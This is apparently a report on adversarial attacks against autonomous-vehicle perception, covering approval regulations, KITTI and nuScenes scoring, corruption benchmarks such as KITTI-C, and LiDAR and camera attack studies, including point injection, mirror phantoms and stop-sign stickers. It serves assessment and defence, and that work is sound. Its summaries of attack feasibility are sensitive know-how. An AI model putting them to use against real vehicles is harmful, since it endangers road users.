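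Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to follow a controlled process for software updates, which matters because a retrained network can lose resistance to an attack that the previous version withstood. Under Regulation No. 155, the manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's technical performance with respect to cybersecurity. On the narrow reading, greater sensitivity to stickers would not count as such a change, so the authority might never learn of it.

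The Netherlands has proposed another management system for AI in vehicles, which would cover training data, model development and monitoring. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it would avoid the need for AI test procedures for individual products and for new approvals when a model changes. This would help manufacturers, who update their networks often. But an audit of the development process cannot show whether a particular network misses a particular kind of sticker, and the proposal would make a compulsory attack test less likely.

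### The European Union

The EU applies the UN regulations and also has its own binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A later amendment covers automated parking systems that drive with the help of perception sensors in the building. Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to consider interactions with external systems, so the assessment for such a parking system has to include the building's sensors.

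The AI Act has the most explicit legal wording on adversarial inputs. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. A deceptive sticker clearly meets that description, which does not mention electronic components.

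However, this clause does not apply directly to vehicles in the version the EU adopted in 2024. The Act leaves products such as cars and aircraft to their existing approval laws and instructs the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A later revision of Regulation 2022/1426 could therefore make adversarial examples part of vehicle approval. "Take into account" is a fairly weak instruction, and even the original clause does not specify a test.

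In 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre had already recommended more than this in a joint report on AI in autonomous driving. They discussed attacks such as stickers on stop signs and paint on the road, and recommended regular security assessments of AI components throughout a vehicle's life, including systematic validation of models and data. The recommendations are not binding, but they would make a sensible supplement to Regulation No. 155, because a manufacturer would need regular assessments to notice that an update had weakened a vehicle's defenses.

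### The United States

NHTSA's 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity advises manufacturers to consider manipulation of sensor signals, including modified road signs, LiDAR and radar jamming and spoofing, camera blinding, and inputs that trigger false detections in machine-learning systems. It is therefore much clearer than Regulation No. 155 about what belongs in a risk assessment, but it is voluntary and does not describe a test.

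No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and has proposed 15 possible chapters, listed by GlobalAutoRegs. They include safety cases, work zones, crashworthiness and testing methods, but none is dedicated to cybersecurity. Sensor attacks could still be covered under testing methods. The public can comment until July 31, 2027, and could request a cybersecurity chapter.

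US law would require a binding test of sensor attacks to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards. A test with one standard deceptive sticker would be objective, but manufacturers could train their systems for that sticker alone. A test in which skilled people try to invent a new attack would provide better evidence, but it might not be objective, because two teams could get different results on the same car.

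The public seems to support some form of perception testing. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. The question was not about attacks, and such a test could easily consist of ordinary targets in good light. Consumer Reports also wants independent assessment of safety cases and warns that without it, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise".

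### China

China relies more on mandatory national standards. GB 44495, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation No. 155, it requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it adds specific technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data security. These requirements and methods make it harder for a manufacturer to choose only convenient tests, though the four areas fit hacking better than physical attacks on perception, such as stickers that mislead a camera.

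GB 44721, the standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, appeared on July 30, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027 and to all types a year later. At the UN working party's January 2026 meeting, China's representative described the national rules as based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). That makes GB 44721 a plausible place for a compulsory perception attack test, since China's GB 44495 already prescribes test methods where the UN leaves them to the manufacturer.

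## What KITTI and other driving datasets measure

Approval rules set no pass mark for perception under attack, but researchers have scored perception on public datasets since 2012. Papers on detectors and attacks usually report these scores, so a manufacturer may well offer them as evidence. The best-known dataset is KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. KITTI scores help compare detectors but provide almost no evidence of attack resilience.

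### Five days in Karlsruhe

Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun introduced KITTI in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012) because they thought the field lacked demanding benchmarks that resembled real driving. They fitted a Volkswagen station wagon with four cameras, a 64-beam LiDAR and a precise positioning unit. Many existing algorithms that did well on established datasets performed poorly on the new recordings. According to a companion paper, *Vision meets Robotics* by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, they recorded only in daytime, on five days between September 26 and October 3, 2011. The paper leaves recording at night, in tunnels, and in fog or rain to future work.

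The LiDAR turned ten times a second and triggered the cameras whenever it faced forward, so each image closely matches a point cloud of about 120,000 points. The team recalibrated the sensors after each day's recording. Hired annotators drew 3D boxes around the objects and sorted them into eight classes, including cars, vans, pedestrians, cyclists and trams.

The detection benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labeled objects in total, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. The training and test images come from different drives, so a detector cannot score well by memorizing a street. The test labels are not public, so researchers running their own experiments usually split the training images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation.

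Geiger and colleagues favored scenes with many unobstructed objects facing in different directions when choosing images for KITTI. This selection makes the comparison demanding, but because of it an assessor cannot convert a miss rate on KITTI into misses per kilometer of ordinary driving.

KITTI sorts the labeled objects into three levels of difficulty and ranks detectors by their results at the moderate level:

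| Level | Minimum height in the image | Visibility | Maximum share outside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 pixels | Fully visible | 15% |
| Moderate | 25 pixels | Partly hidden | 30% |
| Hard | 25 pixels | Difficult to see | 50% |

Because of the height limit, a detector could score 100% at the moderate level without ever detecting a stopped car early enough to avoid it at 100 km/h. Each camera covers about 90 degrees with 1,392 pixels, so a car 1.5 meters tall appears 25 pixels tall at roughly 42 meters. Missing the car beyond that distance doesn't lower the detector's score, but the vehicle in the highway example needs about 78 meters to stop from that speed.

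### From boxes to average precision

KITTI judges whether a detection is correct by comparing the detected box with the labeled one, using intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area the two boxes cover). The overlap must be at least 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. If a detector draws two boxes around one car, the second counts as a false alarm.

Two ratios follow from these counts:

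- precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct;
- recall is the share of the labeled objects that the detector finds.

If engineers lower the confidence threshold for accepting boxes, recall rises, but precision usually falls because more false alarms get through. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number:

AP = (1/40) × Σ *p*<sub>max</sub>(*r*), for *r* = 1/40, 2/40, …, 40/40

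Here *p*<sub>max</sub>(*r*) is the highest precision the detector achieves at a recall of *r* or more, or zero if it never reaches that recall.

Until October 2019, KITTI calculated AP from precision at 11 recall levels, starting at zero. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that a single correct detection in the whole dataset therefore earned an AP of 1/11, or 9.1%, which was more than several published methods scored. The paper's own camera-only detector scored 15.0% on moderate cars in 3D with the old formula and 7.6% with the new one. AP figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

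Scores also depend on the type of box. KITTI has separate benchmarks for 2D boxes in the image, 3D boxes, and boxes seen from above. The detector that scored 7.6% in 3D scored 89.2% in 2D. It found most of the cars in the image but could not place them accurately in space.

The 3D criterion's strictness has little to do with safety. If a detector draws a box of exactly the right size for a car 3.9 meters long, but places it 70 centimeters too far forward, the overlap is just under 70%. KITTI then records both a missed car and a false alarm, although the error would hardly affect a vehicle that has to brake for that car.

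### Ten hidden cars

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labeled cars and a detector finds 900 of them. An attacker then hides ten of the 900, each directly ahead of the vehicle at close range. Recall falls only from 90% to 89%, but each miss could cause a crash.

The effect on AP depends partly on rounding. The detector reaches 36 of the 40 recall levels before the attack and 35 afterward, so AP falls from 90% to 87.5%. If it had found 920 cars before the attack, its recall afterward would be 91%, still above the 36th level, and AP would not change. In both cases, AP would be the same if the ten missed cars were parked on the other side of the street.

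Small drops like these look harmless compared with the differences between ordinary research designs. On KITTI's 2D leaderboard for cars, about one percentage point separates 21st place from 85th.

KITTI's detection benchmark scores each image separately, so ten misses on ten different streets count the same as missing one object in ten consecutive frames as the vehicle approaches it. At ten frames a second, those consecutive misses would last one second, during which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels 28 meters.

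An assessor can get a more useful number from the same recordings by counting only objects in the vehicle's path and within its stopping distance. If 50 of the 1,000 cars are in that zone and the detector originally found them all, the attack cuts recall in the zone from 100% to 80%. KITTI's labels include the positions needed for this calculation, but its camera images would still provide little information about cars far down a highway.

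### What nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset add

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020) describe *nuScenes* as the first dataset with the full sensor suite of an autonomous vehicle, including six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. It has 1,000 labeled scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded at different times of day and in different weather. The car averaged only 16 km/h, so nuScenes is much better evidence about dense city traffic than about highways.

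nuScenes treats a detection as correct if its center is close enough to the labeled center on the ground, which is more forgiving of small offsets than KITTI's overlap rule. Its main score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), gives half its weight to AP, averaged over ten classes. The other half comes from errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

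Including speed in the score is valuable because a vehicle may not brake for a stopped car that it believes is moving with the traffic. But the speed term carries only a tenth of the weight, and it falls to zero once the average error reaches 1 meter per second, so average errors of 1 and 20 meters per second lower the score equally.

*3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a survey, reports 12 million 3D boxes in the Waymo Open Dataset and just over 200,000 in KITTI. One of Waymo's main scores weights each correct detection by how accurately the detector estimates the object's heading. An accurate heading helps planning software predict where a car will go.

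None of the three datasets appears to contain staged attacks or labeled camera or LiDAR faults. KITTI does mark gaps of about a second in its positioning data, which the team filled by interpolation. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, groups all three among the "clean" datasets that researchers build robustness tests from.

### Adding fog, snow and lost beams

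Researchers could test robustness on recordings of real bad weather, but such datasets are small and come from other cities and vehicles. If a detector does worse on them, the cause may be the weather, the city or the unfamiliar sensors.

Even within nuScenes, comparisons between conditions are hard to interpret. CenterPoint, a LiDAR-only detector, averages 57% AP in daytime scenes and 31% at night. LiDAR supplies its own light, so the night scenes must differ in some way other than darkness, perhaps in which objects appear. Adding simulated fog to an existing recording avoids this problem because only the fog changes.

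In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 disturbances, each at five levels of severity. They applied these to the validation data of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the disturbances, mainly because KITTI lacks the timing and position data that some disturbances need.

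Two other suites are narrower. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies eight disturbances at three severities to LiDAR data alone. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a tool that adds disturbances to nuScenes for testing camera-LiDAR fusion.

The table shows how Dong and Kong's teams simulate some typical problems.

| Problem | Simulation |
|---|---|
| Fog | Weaken each LiDAR echo according to its distance, and replace it with an echo from the fog if that is stronger |
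| Snow | Scatter virtual snow particles and calculate how much of each laser beam they reflect |
| Dust or insects on the LiDAR | Pick several beams at random and delete all their points |
| Dark vehicles that reflect little light | Delete a random share of the points on vehicles |
| Interference from other LiDARs | Move a small random share of the points by a large random distance |
| Camera and LiDAR out of alignment | Add random errors to the calibration matrix |
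| Delayed data | Combine one sensor's current data with older data from the other |

The fog model is the most closely based on physics of these. An echo from distance *R* keeps a fraction e<sup>−2α*R*</sup> of its strength, where α describes how dense the fog is and the factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. In the heaviest fog that Dong and colleagues simulate, α is 0.06 per meter, so an echo from a car 30 meters away keeps about 3% of its strength, compared with 74% in their lightest fog.

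Severity can be a physical quantity, such as fog density or snowfall rate, or the share of points that the software deletes. Dong and colleagues adjusted the levels so that a person could still detect the objects, except in two disturbances that can remove all of an object's points. This is a fair way to compare detectors, since a detector shouldn't be penalized for missing something invisible. It also limits how hard the test can get, whereas an attacker doesn't have to keep objects detectable.

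### How detectors cope with disturbances

Dong and colleagues summarize a detector's results by averaging AP over every disturbance and severity:

AP<sub>cor</sub> = (1/|*C*|) × Σ<sub>*c*</sub> (1/5) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> AP<sub>*c*,*s*</sub>

*C* is the set of disturbances, *c* is one of them, and *s* is its severity from 1 to 5. Kong and colleagues instead use two relative scores. The first is a detector's errors divided by those of a baseline detector under the same disturbance, and the second is the detector's accuracy under disturbance divided by its accuracy on clean data. These scores help a researcher choose between detectors, but they don't show that a detector is good enough, because a detector could beat the baseline and still miss many cars.

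Dong and colleagues tested 24 detectors and found that those with higher accuracy on clean data usually also did better under disturbance. Camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable. The largest drops came from motion-related problems, such as fast-moving objects and errors in correcting a LiDAR scan for the vehicle's own movement. The scoring may account for some of these drops. If the simulation shifts a pedestrian's points by a few tens of centimeters but leaves the label in place, a detector that follows the points can fail the overlap test even though it detected the pedestrian.

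Kong and colleagues tested 34 models that either detect objects or assign a class to every LiDAR point. The more accurate models often made fewer errors under disturbance, but they did not keep a larger share of their clean accuracy. Some of the newest point-classification models were less robust than an older baseline.

Dong and colleagues' main finding, that fusion detectors are more robust, holds up well on nuScenes-C but less well on KITTI-C. In fog on KITTI-C, the LiDAR-only detector PV-RCNN scored 89% on easy cars, while the two fusion detectors scored 65% and 68%. Misalignment between the sensors, which cannot affect a LiDAR-only detector, reduced the fusion detectors' scores from about 92% to 42% and 51%. These results support Gupta and Passerone's warning that a disturbance in one stream can spread through early and mid-level fusion.

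The suite's simulated rain seems realistic for LiDAR but too harsh for cameras. On nuScenes, CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, averaged 56% in simulated rain and 54% in real rain. BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, averaged 25% in simulated rain and 44% in real rain.

PointPillars, the LiDAR-only detector that Khan and Hasan attacked with phantoms, scored 51% for pedestrians on clean data and 0.05% in KITTI-C's simulated fog. Since the fog figure is an average over five severities, the score in the lightest fog can't have been above 0.25%. Visibility in that fog is about 600 meters, which should not hide a pedestrian 20 meters away, so the simulation or the scoring may be partly responsible for the low score. Whatever the cause, PointPillars' average of 39% over all disturbances does not show that it failed almost completely in one of them.

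Researchers still rely on these suites. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. The detectors it compares all score between 87.8% and 88.1% on clean KITTI, so clean data barely separates them any more. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses only the rain, fog and strong sunlight from KITTI-C. An assessor shown a "KITTI-C score" should therefore ask which disturbances it includes.

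### Perception disturbances in ISO 34502

ISO 34502, published in 2022, covers how to choose test scenarios for automated driving on highways and similar limited-access roads. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, in the surrounding traffic or in controlling the vehicle. Perception disturbances can come from the sensor (a dirty or badly mounted camera), from the space between the sensor and the object (fog or glare) or from the object (a dark car that reflects little laser light). Most of the disturbances in KITTI-C and Robo3D fit this scheme.

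An ISO 34502 scenario unfolds over time. A vehicle might approach a stopped car in fog at a set speed, and the test is whether it avoids a collision. KITTI-C instead adds fog to single images and point clouds and measures how well a detector's boxes match the objects. An engineer could use KITTI-C to find with little effort which disturbances hurt a detector most, then build full scenarios around those.

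Like ISO 21448, ISO 34502 does not cover cybersecurity. A team that works through the standard's perception disturbances will test for dirt on the LiDAR, but nothing in the standard would lead the team to test for laser attacks on it.

### Why a good average does not limit the worst case

KITTI-C includes 120 disturbed versions of each recording, made by applying 24 disturbances at five severities. A detector that worked perfectly on 119 versions and found nothing in the last would still average above 99%. That average would not reflect the detector's vulnerability to an attacker who can create the one condition in which it fails.

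An attacker can also create conditions that the suite doesn't test. One disturbance in KITTI-C deletes up to 30% of all LiDAR points at random, which lowers PV-RCNN's score on easy cars only from 92.1% to 92.0%. Random deletion thins out every object but almost never removes one completely. Even if a distant car has only 20 points, the chance that all of them disappear is 0.3<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 29 billion. An attacker who can choose which points to delete has to remove only those 20 out of roughly 120,000. Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a LiDAR in a similar way on a real road.

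The same thing happens with camera images. A very simple detector might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1 and add up the results. If every pixel becomes one step brighter or darker at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 100. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the total in the same direction, so it moves by 10,000. Real networks are much more complicated, but this is a large part of why they can cope with heavy random noise and still fail on a faint pattern designed by an attacker.

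Testers could run a million random deletions without trying the one that hides the car, so more random tests would not solve the problem. To set a limit on the worst case, they would need either a proof that covers every change an attacker could make or a search as thorough as an attacker's. Kong and colleagues make the same distinction, describing adversarial examples as a way to test a model's worst case and their own suite as a study of natural disturbances. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) built *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a separate attack-testing tool, partly because clean benchmarks do not expose such weaknesses.

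Although a good score on KITTI-C doesn't settle whether a detector can resist attack, a poor one is a reason to doubt that it can, because the worst case can't be better than the average. If a detector loses half its accuracy when the calibration is slightly off, an attacker who can disturb the calibration will do at least that much damage.

### What the scores are good for

Interpreting an attack's effect requires baseline scores measured without the attack, as the road test of the AT128 LiDAR showed. Public datasets make these baseline measurements easy to repeat, and researchers have built attack benchmarks on the same recordings.

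A fixed set of recordings is also a good way to check software updates. If a new network misses cars that the old one found in the same images, engineers can find out before the update reaches any vehicles. They can repeat the comparison with simulated fog or misalignment, and the disturbances that cause the most errors are sensible starting points for testers simulating attacks.

None of the standards and approval rules in the previous two sections requires a KITTI score, or a minimum score on any other public dataset. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found that safety standards did not specify how to carry out perception tests. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, came closest in the version they reviewed. It called for at least the rates of missed objects and false alarms,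 but let manufacturers decide how to provide the evidence. Gupta and Passerone outline, as a direction for future research, a standardized robustness assessment built from datasets, metrics and test protocols.

Hoss and colleagues use a definition of testing that requires conditions, a correct answer to compare with, a way of measuring the difference and a criterion for what is acceptable. KITTI supplies everything except the criterion, which helps explain why a KITTI score cannot simply become a requirement. Nobody has shown that an AP of 95% is safe and 90% is not, and the example of the ten hidden cars suggests that no such threshold exists.

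A compulsory KITTI score would also reveal little about the network in a production car. Detectors on the leaderboard are trained on data that KITTI's own cameras and LiDAR recorded in 2011. A production car has different sensors, and Kong and colleagues found that the sensor setup affects how well a model withstands disturbances. The manufacturer would have to train a separate network for KITTI. It would be more useful to require the manufacturer to apply the same methods to recordings from the car's own sensors, and to report missed objects by distance and position in the vehicle's path.

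## Tests that include an attacker

A corruption suite such as KITTI-C applies disturbances its designers chose in advance, while an attack test searches for the most harmful input within limits the testers set. The result depends on those limits as much as on the detector, so an assessor who doesn't know them can conclude little from a report that the network withstood the attack.

### What the testers have to decide

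Suppose testers want to know whether a sticker can hide the stopped car on the highway. They first define the attacker's goal, such as keeping the car off the object list until the approaching vehicle can no longer stop in time. They also decide what the attacker knows about the network and what the attacker can touch, which here includes the back of the stopped car but not the approaching vehicle's software.

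The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change, such as the size of a sticker, how far LiDAR points may move, or the number of false points. A black-box attack also needs a query budget, which limits how many times the attacker can run the model.

Within those limits, the attacker tries to solve

max<sub>δ ∈ *B*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)

Here *x* is the original sensor data, δ is the change, *B* is the set of changes that the budget allows, *f* is the model and *y* is the correct answer. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel or point. A black-box attacker tries changes and keeps the ones that work. For a printed object, a single δ has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker maximizes the average loss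 over them.

Neither kind of search is sure to find the maximum. If it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed.

Testers usually report either accuracy under attack, often as a share of accuracy on clean data, or the attack success rate. The success rate depends on which objects they count. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 cars on clean data and 60 under attack, including the same 20. Counting every miss gives a success rate of 60%, while leaving out the 20 cars it missed anyway gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, leave out objects the detector missed on clean data. They also count an attack as successful if the detector still finds the object but with a confidence below 0.15. On their Waymo data, this measure differed from the standard one by at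 most two percentage points, but the difference can be much larger, as a stop-sign study described below shows.

The number of trials matters too. If an attack fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and the trials would have to be independent, which repeated runs of the same scene are not.

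### LiDAR-SHIELD

Gkillas and colleagues released LiDAR-SHIELD in October 2026. Most attack tools require testers to install the target network inside the tool, which can mean rebuilding its whole software environment. LiDAR-SHIELD leaves the network in its own environment and communicates with it through three interfaces:

- "info" returns a description of the model and the input it expects;
- "forward" takes a LiDAR scan and returns the model's output;
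- "gradient" returns the gradient of the loss for that scan.

Only white-box attacks need the gradient. A small adapter converts each dataset into the format that the attack software needs.

With this arrangement, a manufacturer could keep a confidential network on its own servers and let an outsider attack it, but the outsider would have to trust that the network behind the interfaces is the one in the car. The tool tests only LiDAR networks, without the cameras, fusion or tracking that might catch an error.

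Gkillas and colleagues attacked two detectors, SECOND and PointPillars, on KITTI and on 3,000 scans from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. SECOND divides the space around the vehicle into small boxes (voxels), and PointPillars divides it into vertical columns. The table shows how much of its average precision on clean data each detector kept under attack. For attacks that add points, it gives the worst result across three budgets.

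| Data | Detector | Points moved up to 5 cm | Points moved up to 10 cm | 1.5% of points removed | 300 points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | SECOND | 91% | 65% | 68% | 65% |
| KITTI | PointPillars | 33% | 11% | 57% | 76% |
| CARLA | SECOND | 89% | 73% | 85% | 77% |
| CARLA | PointPillars | 23% | 3% | 80% | 90% |

Moving points did by far the most damage to PointPillars. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also found that moving points was more harmful than adding new ones. LiDAttack, a black-box attack that added just 20 points near each target, reduced SECOND's score on KITTI from 70.4% to 52.5%.

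The team also attacked networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every part of a scan. The score for these networks is the intersection over union, averaged over all classes. On the SemanticKITTI dataset, the strongest white-box attack reduced the LENet network's score from 64.7% to 34.7%. On SemanticPOSS, which was recorded on a campus, LENet's score fell from 52.7% to 28.8%. Two other networks lost about as much as LENet when the team attacked all three with the same medium budget.

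Gkillas and colleagues' results contradict their description of white-box attacks as establishing an upper bound on the risk. On SemanticKITTI, with the same attack budget, LENet scored 38.3% under the white-box attack and 19.5% under the black-box attack. An attacker who knows more can't be weaker, so the white-box search must have missed much worse inputs. One likely reason is that its steps were so small that it could only just reach the edge of its budget. An assessor who sees this pattern should ask for a stronger search, and assessors should always use the worst result from several attacks.

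### Which of these attacks could a device produce?

Gkillas and colleagues do not say which of their attacks would work outside a computer, but what each one changes gives a good indication.

Both attacks on LENet change the grid of numbers that software computes from a LiDAR scan. The grid has 65,536 cells on SemanticKITTI, and the attacks can adjust each cell separately. An attacker would need access to the vehicle's software to do that, so a roadside device could not produce either attack.

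An attacker also cannot move each point separately by a few centimeters. The sensor determines the direction of each beam, so a false echo can change only a point's distance along the beam. To shift that distance by 10 centimeters, a device would have to control the echo's timing to within 0.7 billionths of a second, for roughly 120,000 points per scan.

The removal attack removes up to 1.5% of the points, or about 1,800 in a KITTI scan, and selects each one individually. Real removal attacks, like the one by Sato and colleagues, remove a whole region and can't select points as precisely. But they can remove a complete pedestrian, which may be worse for the vehicle.

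Adding points is more realistic. Sato and colleagues injected about 1,000 false points per scan into an older LiDAR, so adding 300 is plausible, though placing each one precisely would be hard. LiDAttack's 20 points near a single object seem the most feasible. But the attacker gets up to 1,000 attempts at each target on an unchanging scan, which would not happen on a road.

The most alarming figure in the table, 3%, therefore comes from an attack that nobody could carry out from the roadside. Engineers can still learn from it that PointPillars is very sensitive to small position errors, but assessors shouldn't read it as an estimate of risk.

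### Benchmarks that disagree

Chandorkar and colleagues tested four LiDAR detectors against five attacks on nuScenes and Waymo data. When an attack moved points on nuScenes, PointPillars, which divides space into columns, lost 10% of its average precision for cars, while CenterPoint, which uses voxels, lost 66%. They conclude that using columns makes a detector more robust to moved points, whereas Gkillas and colleagues suggest that it makes a detector less robust. The two teams used different data, attacks and budgets, and neither result justifies a general rule about which design is safer.

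Their results also differ for LiDAttack, which lowered SECOND's score by a quarter in one study and typically lowered detectors' scores by less than 2.6% in the other. The small losses are too little evidence for Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that the models are robust to black-box attacks, because they come from a single attack that did about ten times as much damage in the other study.

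The study also found that most attacks had more trouble hiding objects within 20 meters, which return many LiDAR points, than hiding distant ones. But attacks that moved points or targeted the network's internal features worked about equally well at both distances.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine cameras with radar, three that estimate depth and two that detect objects. Blurring or distorting the front camera's images reduced the average precision of both object detectors by up to 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points reduced it by less than 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that such models first propose objects from the images and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This protects them from false radar points, but it also prevents radar from restoring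 an object that the camera missed.

The 25% drop may understate the problem. Both detectors' scores stopped falling at about three quarters of their original value, whichever kind of blur the team applied. If the scores cover all six nuScenes cameras, the detectors had probably lost almost everything in front of the car and kept their detections from the other five cameras. The team also didn't optimize the blur against the models, so the attacks are closer to the disturbances in KITTI-C than to a real search for the most damaging blur.

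Li and colleagues describe their test unusually completely compared with other tests of camera-LiDAR fusion, such as ATLAS, and include the four viewing angles for each designed object. They call the objects' range of 5 to 15 meters critical for safety. But with the delay and braking assumed in the highway example, a vehicle going faster than about 39 km/h can't stop within 15 meters. At higher speeds, the outcome depends on distances beyond 15 meters, which the test leaves out.

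Detectors that merge several camera views into a bird's-eye view need to be tested against adversarial 3D objects, because good results against flat patches could give false confidence. According to *SABER* (2025), earlier studies found that this design and the use of several frames generally help against flat patches. Gupta and Passerone report that SABER's 3D objects, which look consistent from every camera, consistently degraded several such detectors.

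### The reporting scheme of Gupta and Passerone

In February 2026, Gupta and Passerone proposed a common format for reporting such tests. Researchers would state how they trained the model, what the attacker knows and can access, the perturbation budget, the defenses in place, the number of trials and the statistical analysis. They would report accuracy on clean, disturbed and attacked data, the attack success rate, the number of queries and whether the attack transfers to other models. For tests in simulation, they would add collision rates, emergency braking and time to collision (the time left before impact at the current speeds). The format also covers computing delay and energy use.

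With reports like these, an assessor could probably tell why LiDAttack did so much more damage in one study than in the other. The scheme sets no pass marks. It also doesn't include a check on whether a physical device could produce the attack, which would be a valuable addition.

### From missed frames to crashes

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much hiding a stop sign from a detector affects driving. They filmed printed signs from 4 to 45 meters away and recorded how often each detector found them. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The car made ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The five attacks had average success rates from 5% to 71%, but the car never ran the stop sign.

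The attack with the 71% success rate shows how misleading an average can be:

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Beyond 20 meters, the detector never found the ordinary sign or the altered one. The average still counts those distances, which make up five of its nine ranges, as complete success for the attacker. Between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attack had a real effect only within 10 meters, and a car traveling at 25 mph that brakes at 6 meters per second squared must start braking before that point to stop at the sign.

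Tracking software can also cancel an attack, much as sign memory does in production cars. A tracker typically keeps an object until the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each frame, independently of the others, it has a 53% chance of hiding the sign for six given frames in a row, but only a 1.5% chance for 40. The simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range, whereas real misses tend to come in runs, so it may have overstated the tracker's protection.

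Braking distance can also determine whether an attack makes a car run a stop sign. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 meters to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 meters per second squared, and 36 meters if it brakes gently, at 3.4. One attack hid the sign in 12% of frames at 20 to 25 meters and in 96% at 30 to 35 meters. The car always stopped in time when it braked hard, but when it braked gently it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

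The researchers then redesigned this attack to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking. Its average success rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but in their main setup at 35 mph, the car ran the stop sign in every trial, up from none. They also tested an older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt. Even without the redesign, it caused collisions in 60% to 100% of trials at 35 mph, depending on the detector. The harmless results for stop signs therefore don't mean that hiding attacks generally have little effect on driving.

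### Errors that grow on the way to the brakes

Later stages of the driving software can also make an error worse. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, describes how a tracker can turn an intermittent false object into a steady one. Prediction software may then project the object's movement across the vehicle's path. An attacker who can only create a false car at medium range could therefore make the vehicle brake hard.

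*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack in which a roadside mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses and creates a phantom obstacle. In recordings from a real vehicle, a detector labeled the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans. That figure understates the threat, because the planner in the open-source system Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path, whatever its label. In recordings with the largest mirror, the phantom blocked the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans.

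In simulation, Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs, ten at each of two mirror angles. At one angle, the median stop lasted 0.9 seconds, yet when the team added a following car, that car hit the stopped vehicle from behind in all five runs. The Autoware vehicle was turning slowly, so the crashes would probably have been minor, but a score for the detector alone would not have predicted them.

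An attack can cause a needless stop using genuine sensor data. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an attacker delays LiDAR scans inside the vehicle's software. In simulation, this made Autoware brake hard for a car that had already passed. Each scan was correct when the sensor recorded it, so a frame-by-frame accuracy test could miss the attack.

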